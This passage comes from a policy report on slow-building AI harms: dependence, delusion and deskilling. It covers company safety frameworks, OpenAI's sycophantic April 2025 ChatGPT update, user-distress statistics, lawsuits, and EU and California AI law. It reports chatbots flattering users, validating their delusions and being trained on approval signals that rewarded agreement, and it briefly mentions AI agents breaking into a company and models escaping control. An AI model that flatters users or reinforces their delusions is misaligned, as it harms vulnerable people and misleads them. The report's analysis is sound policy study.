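One detail needs correcting, because only one of the two papers on addiction that they cite is from 2025. It is a position paper that compares highly personalised AI to "digital heroin". The other, from 2023, is about when to suggest that users take a break.

The conclusion would hold even if the search missed nine out of every ten relevant papers. The true number would then be 100, or about 5% of the more than 2,000 papers on AI safety that year. But the search doesn't show that technical researchers have done nothing on deskilling.

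### Why these harms get less attention

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer several untested explanations for this neglect, including regulation, the visibility of some harms in a model's output, and academics' tendency to follow the companies. They also suggest that companies want products people find useful and trustworthy, and have little commercial reason to tell users to log off. Finally, they suggest that harms that are easy to detect are easier to work on, which suits academics who need to publish.

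The frameworks provide mixed evidence for these explanations. OpenAI returned to manipulation in a document written to satisfy new laws, which fits the explanation about regulation. Testing for weapons risks fits it less well. According to GovAI, the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, so at least some of the testing came before the law.

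Companies evidently also take on difficult tests when they are worried enough about a harm, or about being blamed for it. OpenAI's methods of testing for weapons risks, for example, can include laboratory studies and other expensive work by outside experts.

The commercial explanation is more persuasive. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that companies already cut off users of free plans for several hours once they reach a usage limit, so they could technically do the same for compulsive users. Such a restriction would need good evidence, since it might also cut off lonely people who benefit from the conversation. But companies would least like to turn away paying customers, some of whom may be the most dependent users.

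Companies have also helped research on these harms, and some of the most useful studies come from the companies themselves or from academics working with them.

### Research outside the frameworks

One of those studies, by Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT over four weeks. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that people who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to the tests it runs before releasing a model, too late to appear in the documents Chalkidis and Søgaard reviewed.

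Anthropic has measured something close to harm B in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, with methods designed to protect users' privacy. They looked for conversations that might distort users' picture of reality, lead them to judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" and rated its severity.

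About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder forms occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. In some of the severe cases, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

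These figures measure the potential for harm, because the researchers could see what Claude wrote but mostly not what happened to the user afterwards. Someone who sends a message that an AI wrote may be glad they did. The rates are also a poor measure of whether users lose skills, which can happen even when every answer is accurate.

Even so, a rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 770 severe cases per million conversations. Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. A company that trains its models on user approval may therefore be rewarding the behaviour it wants to prevent.

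Unlike a test under a framework, a study like this doesn't commit the company to a response. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would call for specific protections if the company found that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it sets no rate of severe reality distortions at which Anthropic would have to retrain a model. Anthropic might well retrain the model anyway if it found that the rate had doubled.

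### The case for narrow frameworks

The companies have good reasons to keep their frameworks short. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and says its usage policy and research on societal impacts address other risks it considers important. Google likewise describes its framework as an addition to its other safety practices.

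A long list could also weaken the rules for weapons. Staff who have to assess forty risks before every release will spend less time on each, and a company that had to stop development whenever a model might encourage dependence would soon find a way around the rule. Whether a harm can be corrected also matters, since a developer can quickly change a chatbot that flatters people, but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

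Correction does less for people who have already been harmed, and it depends on the company noticing the harm. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release makes sense for slow harms, because a test before release can't include months of use. But monitoring needs a threshold as much as testing does. Using rates like Anthropic's, a company could publish the maximum share of conversations with severe distortions that it would tolerate, and commit to changing or withdrawing a model that exceeded it. It could do this in a separate policy, without changing its framework for weapons.

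## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. It already knew about sycophancy, and its rules for models discouraged it, but it did not require any model to pass a test for sycophancy before release. The same month, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework for catastrophic capabilities.

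It is harder to establish whether chatbots that behave like this make people ill. OpenAI has published figures on how many of its users show signs of distress, and plaintiffs in 33 coordinated lawsuits in California blame ChatGPT for suicides, delusions and other harm. Neither the figures nor the lawsuits have settled the question so far.

### Four days in April

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took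 about 24 hours.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account of the update. Flattery was the update's mildest effect. OpenAI wrote that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could affect mental health and lead people to rely on the chatbot emotionally. These effects are close to harm B, in which a person becomes dependent on a chatbot or has a delusion that it confirms.

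### How training came to favour agreement

OpenAI first trains a chat model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes the highly rated replies more likely. Separate signals might measure whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

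The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and included fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simple formula shows how that could happen:

reward = w × primary score + (1 − w) × user approval

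Suppose a user tells the chatbot they plan to quit work and live on savings. An honest reply, that the money will run out in four months, scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 6 on the primary signal and 9 on user approval. If the primary signal's weight, w, is 0.8 and user approval gets the remaining 0.2, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. The flattering reply scores higher when w is below two thirds.

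The numbers are invented, but they help explain why OpenAI's staff could approve each change separately. If three changes each lowered w by 0.06, any one alone would look harmless, because w would still be 0.74. Together they would lower w to 0.62, and the model would learn to flatter.

OpenAI's first account blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. This fits the second account, since a thumbs-up records how someone feels when they read a reply, not whether they are glad of it a month later. Similarly, Anthropic's study of real conversations found that users tended to prefer those that risked distorting their judgment.

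OpenAI made this diagnosis itself, a week after the event, and called it an early assessment. The role of memory is especially uncertain, since OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### What the checks before release showed

OpenAI tested the new model on sets of prepared questions, known as offline evaluations, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a release. These dealt mostly with malicious users but included questions about suicide and health. It had some tests for hallucination and deception too, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

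OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that had helped train the model, so it was likely to repeat the mistake instead of revealing it.

The only warning came from some expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were concerned more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly included in the hands-on testing.

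OpenAI acknowledged that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy", meaning tests that a model goes through before release. It said it had research under way on mirroring and emotional reliance, but that this work had not yet become part of the release process. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

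Managers trusted the good measurements over a few testers' negative impressions and released the update. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

### Would a test have stopped the update?

The missing test didn't make the model sycophantic, because the reward signals did that. It only helps explain why OpenAI released the model anyway.

Researchers had described sycophancy years before OpenAI released the update, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes one definition in which a model tailors its replies "to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" without improving the replies. This fairly describes what happened when users' approval became part of the reward. Four OpenAI employees helped write a March 2025 study whose introduction cited evidence that chatbots tend to echo users' beliefs over factual truth. OpenAI already had sycophancy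 on its list of risks, so a longer list would have made no difference.

A test for sycophancy probably would have made a difference. By OpenAI's account, the decision to release the update came down to weighing numbers against testers' subjective impressions, and a bad sycophancy score would have backed those impressions with a number. But a score alone might not have been enough. OpenAI already had tests for deception that couldn't block a launch, and if a sycophancy test had the same status, a bad score could easily have been treated as something to improve in the next version. OpenAI also needed to decide in advance which score would stop a release.

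The kind of test matters too. A simple test might check whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, but a model could pass it and still encourage someone's impulsive decision to stop seeing their family.

OpenAI argues, correctly, that no set of tests will catch everything and that real use reveals problems testers miss. In this case, real use revealed the flattery within a weekend, but flattery is easy to notice in a single reply. If the update had made people gradually more dependent on ChatGPT without changing how it sounded, nobody would have noticed that quickly.

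After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The promise about blocking matters most because it would have changed the decision managers faced in April.

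### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users by then, so these percentages come to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

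These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People had psychosis and mania long before chatbots, and any service with 800 million users will have many who suffer from them. OpenAI's count doesn't distinguish between people who were delusional before they used ChatGPT, people whose delusions it made worse, and people it persuaded to see a doctor. To separate them, researchers would need to know what these users' mental health was like before they started using ChatGPT, and how similar people fared without a chatbot.

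The figure for attachment is a little different, because people can't become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But the figure doesn't show whether the attachment harmed them, or whether they had friends they could have neglected.

The counts may also be too high. OpenAI points out that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 50 in every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the test finds 40 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds 30 people. The test would then flag 70 in 100,000 users, or 0.07%, and more than two in five of them would be false alarms. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

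### A four-week trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), the study with four OpenAI authors, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to talk about anything, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one.

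Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could be due to something else, such as holidays or the season. The link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that heavy use made people lonelier, because participants chose how long to talk.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more informative, and their results are mixed. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People assigned the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text.

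For the second result, Fang and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent with the chatbot. The engaging voice kept people talking for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If an engaging chatbot does harm mainly by keeping people talking, this adjustment removes much of the harm from the comparison. In a further analysis, the advantages of voice faded among people who used the chatbot more.

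The trial was also far too small to detect rare harms. By OpenAI's percentages, a random sample of 981 users would contain, on average, one or two people with heightened attachment and fewer than one with signs of psychosis or mania. The trial took place before the April update, and it varied the chatbot's voice and the topic but not how readily the chatbot agreed with people.

Other research has found benefits. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, and one that suggests chatbots may help prevent suicide. A ban on companion chatbots could therefore hurt some of the people it was meant to protect.

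The case against sycophancy rests partly on experiments with models. In one experiment described in the International AI Safety Report, models trained to sound warm made more errors. This is good evidence that a pleasant manner can come with worse answers, but there is much less evidence on whether worse answers can make users ill.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so the update played no part in his death. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (complaint quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed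 him to seek help more than 100 times and that he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both sides' descriptions of the conversations could be accurate.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". If the plaintiffs are right, the April update worsened an existing problem, and restoring the earlier version left some of that problem in place.

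In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, as Fortune (2025) reported. A taxonomy that counts only harms to users would not include her death.

A San Francisco court brought the first dozen or so cases together in early 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In April, a federal judge let a separate suit over the Connecticut deaths go ahead (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). That ruling addressed whether the suit could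 proceed alongside those in state court, not whether ChatGPT was to blame.

A central dispute in the California cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it's a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which roughly means proving that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. They argue that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was such a defect. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would have to show negligence. The missing sycophancy test could matter more in a negligence claim, since it's easier to call a company careless if it discussed a risk and didn't test for it, but a missing test doesn't prove what caused a particular death.

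On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. A case about misleading claims may be easier to win than one about harm to a user, because the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT made any particular person ill.

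The states also list harm to critical thinking among their examples. That puts a version of harm C, a population that reasons less well, before several courts, but there is little evidence for it and the states will have trouble proving it.

### The new safety tests

In October 2025 OpenAI added two categories to the standard safety tests for future models: emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models grade each reply by checking whether it breaks the company's policies.

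The company compared the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with a version from October that it had trained to handle such conversations better. It also asked clinicians to compare the October version with GPT-4o:

| Subject | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August → October | Fall in bad replies in real use since August | Fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
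| Psychosis and mania | 27% → 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | about 80% | 42% |

All the measurements showed an improvement, so the October model was very probably better than the August version. The automated tests likely overstate the improvement. In the test on psychosis and mania, the share of bad replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while OpenAI estimated a 65% drop in real use. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 97% is hard to interpret.

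More importantly, these tests grade replies and don't follow users over time. A chatbot could pass by telling people to call their friends, even if those people talk to it for five hours a day. OpenAI has taken some steps towards covering longer periods. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and says that adults will soon be able to name a trusted contact, who would be alerted if the user might need support. OpenAI has also developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear over time. But OpenAI says this work focuses on self-harm and harm to others. It therefore doesn't cover someone who is slowly becoming dependent on the chatbot.

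None of the new categories covers loss of skill either. A student who gets every answer from ChatGPT shows no sign of distress, so these tests would miss the loss.

One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced its tests. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, alleges that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If the allegations are accurate, OpenAI's existing tests for suicidal conversations should have covered the final weeks, when he told the chatbot what he was thinking. The earlier conversations are harder to classify, because a teenager who discusses Stoic philosophy isn't obviously delusional or attached to a chatbot.

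## EU and California law

The families suing OpenAI rely mostly on general law about defective products and negligence, which helps only after someone has been harmed. AI laws can make a company look for a harm before it releases a model, but only if the harm meets a legal definition. The EU defines systemic risk broadly enough that dependence on chatbots could qualify, although the companies make the first decision about whether it does. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out all three test harms, and the state's separate laws on companion chatbots cover only part of harm B.

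### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Under the Act, such a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that at least equal the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must affect the EU market significantly, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely, for example from one model to the many products that depend on it.

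The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single event. Slow harms can therefore meet it more easily than they can meet the thresholds in most company frameworks.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can fulfil these duties. Signing is voluntary, and companies may fulfil them in other ways. Signatories must always assess four risks. One is that a model helps someone attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or contributes to an accident with them. The others are loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation".

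Harmful manipulation comes closest to the test harms. It includes personalised persuasion that users can't reasonably detect over many turns of conversation, which could describe a chatbot that feeds someone's delusion. But the Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, and a chatbot that flatters everyone because of a training mistake has no obvious strategy or target.

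### How another risk could qualify

Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. They first list risks that the model could pose, using sources such as research papers, incident databases and their own monitoring of released models. They then analyse each risk and decide which are systemic. The Code gives examples that companies must draw on when making the list, including privacy, democratic processes, concentration of power and "public mental health".

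If a company decides that a risk is systemic, the Code requires it to test the model for that risk, estimate how large the risk is, keep monitoring it after release and judge whether it is acceptable by criteria written in advance. Companies have no such criteria for chatbots that distort users' picture of reality. A company can also consider public mental health and conclude that the risk isn't systemic, in which case the Code requires nothing more.

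The main obstacle to counting the test harms as systemic risks is the rule that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Read strictly, this excludes any harm that an older or simpler model could also cause, such as dependence on a companion app. But older models can also leak private data and discriminate, and the Code lists privacy and discrimination among its examples. The strict reading would make those examples nearly pointless, so it seems more sensible to include risks that advanced capabilities make substantially worse.

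On the looser reading, harm B, in which a user becomes dependent on a chatbot or has a delusion that the chatbot confirms, has a good chance of qualifying as a systemic risk. Public mental health is on the list of examples, and the number of users counts as a possible source of systemic risk. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users a week show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. That estimate would be hard to ignore when compiling the list of risks, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed these users.

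The case for covering Harm A, a doctor's loss of unaided skill, is much weaker. The software in the Polish study only marks polyps, so the rules for general-purpose models don't apply to it. If doctors lost skill by working with a general-purpose model, the loss could count as a risk to public health. But the company would have to accept that the risk was specific to advanced capabilities, even though much simpler software may have the same effect.

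Other parts of the AI Act come closer to harm A. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. This helps against misplaced trust but does less to preserve skill, because a doctor who knows about automation bias can still be out of practice.

Harm C, a population that reasons and deliberates less well, would clearly be a risk to "society as a whole" if it happened. It would also be hard to reverse and would grow with the number of users, and the Code treats both features as contributing to systemic risk. But evidence for it is lacking. Under the Code, companies should apply the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment, and should consider how fast people are adopting AI. A company could justify investigating harm C on these grounds, but it could also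 decline to, by calling the harm too speculative.

Regulators have some influence over this choice. Companies must consider relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its Scientific Panel of independent experts. If the panel published a warning about people losing skills, companies would have to consider it when they list risks.

Even then, the tests might be too short. Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That may be long enough to find out whether a model can help plan a cyberattack, but the Chinese students' losses on entrance exams built up over about two years.

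### Thirteen categories of systemic risk

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) shows what a longer list under the same legal definition might contain. The researchers screened 1,452 unique documents, kept 86 and sorted the risks in them into 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare.

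The Code's four compulsory risks correspond to only a few of these categories, mainly control, security and warfare, though manipulation also overlaps with democracy and information. Most of the other categories appear among the Code's types and examples of risk, so companies have to consider them but may drop them after doing so. Governance failure and irreversible change have no direct counterpart among the examples, although the Code counts irreversibility as a feature that can contribute to systemic risk.

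Harm C fits best in two categories, irreversible change and information. Irreversible change covers lasting damage to social structures, cultural norms and human relationships. Information includes effects on "epistemic processes", the ways a society comes to know things. Harm B is harder to place here than in the Code, because there is no category for mental health.

Overreliance appears in a separate list of 50 sources of systemic risk, along with automation bias and AI systems that make personal decisions for people. Treating overreliance as a source is reasonable if the worry is that a bank or hospital will fail when its AI does. But it means overreliance counts only because of what it leads to, so a person's loss of judgment doesn't count as a harm in itself. The rubric in the 2026 expert survey had much the same problem.

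The taxonomy comes from a rapid review and describes what academics have written, without judging whether they are right. Lawmakers could still use its observation that systemic risks usually accumulate, like climate change, and are seldom one-off incidents.

### The ban on manipulation

The AI Act also bans some uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation and deception, and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, applies from December 2026.

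The ban on manipulation covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It applies whether distortion is the technique's aim or only its effect. A company that built a companion chatbot to make lonely people feel guilty about logging off might well break this rule. The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 is a harder case, because OpenAI seems to have produced the flattery by accident, and a court would have to decide whether it was a "purposefully manipulative" technique.

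The ban covers small companion apps, so it can apply to cases of harm B that the rules on systemic risk don't cover. It doesn't address harm A or the imaginary town whose residents get honest, accurate advice, because nobody there is manipulating anyone.

### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose a systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

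So far the most visible enforcement concerns risks on the compulsory list. In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The incidents that year included OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A small team is right to deal with such incidents first, but it will have little time left to ask whether a company was justified in leaving mental health off its list.

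At a meeting on 16 November, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its future work. Uuk summarises an open letter whose signatories make the broader complaint that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations. Such checks would also help with slow harms, since a company's own usage data may be the best evidence of dependence.

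In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including the one on automation bias. Some organisations that use high-risk systems do not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has delayed an overly demanding law without fixing it. But the Omnibus also added the ban on sexual images, so lawmakers can evidently add a specific harm even while trying to lighten the rules.

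### Catastrophic risk in California

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) is much narrower. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it and report the results of their tests.

This law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions. First, the model must contribute to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Second, the harm must come from "a single incident". Third, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. An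 earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Some reporting duties have a lower threshold. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, the developer has to report it within 15 days. But a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot wouldn't normally count, because the developer hasn't lost control of the model in the law's sense.

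### Ten million small losses

If ten million people become slightly worse at their jobs because they rely on AI, and each person's extra mistakes cost an average of $200 per year, the total is $2 billion per year, twice the financial threshold in SB 53. If one in 100,000 of them also makes a fatal mistake they would otherwise have avoided, 100 people die, about twice the threshold for casualties.

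None of this is a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The deaths happen in 100 separate accidents, so the worst single incident kills one person, and the money is lost a few hundred dollars at a time. If the loss of skill spread to a hundred million people, there would be ten times as many accidents, but none would be worse. Lost output also may not count as property damage.

The law wouldn't cover this case even if releasing the model counted as the single incident, because the incident has to involve the model doing one of the things on the law's list, and helping people with their work isn't on it. To cover this case, legislators would have to remove both the single-incident rule and the list of conduct.

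From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so this process is unlikely to prompt a change to that definition.

### A separate law for companion chatbots

Two weeks after SB 53 became law, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that responds in a human-like way and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The two laws differ in almost every respect:

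| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Companion chatbots of any size |
| **Scale of harm** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No minimum number of victims |
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Have a plan for conversations about suicide; remind minors to take breaks |
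| **Receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 |
| **Who can sue** | The attorney general | Anyone the violation injures |
| **Penalty or damages** | Up to $1 million per violation | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

SB 243 deals with suicide much better than with the rest of harm B. A company must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and will have to report how often it does so. The law has no equivalent requirements for users who become delusional or withdraw from their friends.

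It addresses dependence mainly through the reminders, which it requires only for minors, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every evening spends more than 17 hours a week with it and might never see one.

The law almost entirely leaves out the loss of skills. SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, technical assistance or "productivity and analysis related to source information". The last exclusion is sensible in a law about companionship, but a tool that only summarises sources for students may well stop them from learning to summarise sources themselves.

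California has since gone further for children. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to build in mental health resources and alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies could be liable if they fail to act, and that OpenAI supported the law. The time limits come much closer to regulating dependence itself, at least for minors.

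Legislators acted before the evidence was conclusive. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that the full effects of replacing human contact with AI are unknown, but pointed to studies that describe chatbots as addictive and to cases of suicide.

### What a thousand documents cover

The EU and California could be unusual. Researchers from the MIT AI Risk Repository and Georgetown's CSET took a wider view, using a language model to compare over 1,000 laws, proposals and other governance documents with the repository's 24 subdomains. CSET announced the expanded results in April 2026 in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

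The five risks that the most documents covered were security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five that the fewest covered were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm. Overreliance and loss of human agency are in neither group, so each ranks between sixth and nineteenth. This shows that they are not the subjects lawmakers ignore most, but it shows little else.

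The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that most of the documents come from the United States, and most of those from the federal government. Many are proposals that may never become law. The language model also tended to overstate coverage when a document contained general language about governance, which could partly explain why governance failure ranks so high. It might also have counted a bill that requires human oversight as covering loss of agency, even if nobody had considered whether the overseer would keep the necessary skills.

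### The case for narrow definitions

A company has to be able to tell what a law requires of it before anyone knows what will happen. Under SB 53, a developer can check whether its model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and test whether it helps people make weapons. Under a duty to prevent "cognitive decline", the same developer would have to guess which uses of its model were covered. The attorney general would have to prove that AI, rather than poor schools or too little sleep, had made people worse at reasoning, and would probably fail on present evidence.

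Vague rules can also deprive people of useful products. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He feared that this could lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors", according to F3 Law's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* (2025). His fear was reasonable, because it is very hard to show that a chatbot could never say something harmful. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected similarly to a social media law that Newsom signed in 2026. According to Lecher, the group argued that the law defined "addictive features" so broadly that it would effectively ban social media for everyone under 16.

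Covering more harms would also mean more work for companies and regulators. If the AI Office's 36 evaluators had to assess every way a model might affect its users' thinking, they would have less time to assess cyberattack risks. None of this makes SB 53 a bad law, but its definition of catastrophe is not a complete list of the harms worth regulating.

### A law for each harm

Separate laws can answer many of these objections, because legislators can fit the duty and the proof to the harm. Under SB 243, a family doesn't have to show that 50 people died, and a company knows that it needs a plan for suicidal users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as a targeted approach that could influence other states. The law also sends reports to an office with expertise in suicide, which is better suited to handle them than one that prepares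 for earthquakes and biological attacks.

The weakness of this approach is that legislators can't address a harm until somebody notices it. SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, whose parents could tell legislators what had happened to their son. A doctor who slowly loses skill has no comparable story, and patients whose tumours went unnoticed may never find out why. Separate laws also leave the kind of gaps between lists that Kasirzadeh worries about. The EU's open procedure is a partial answer because companies that apply it honestly can catch risks that nobody has written a law about.

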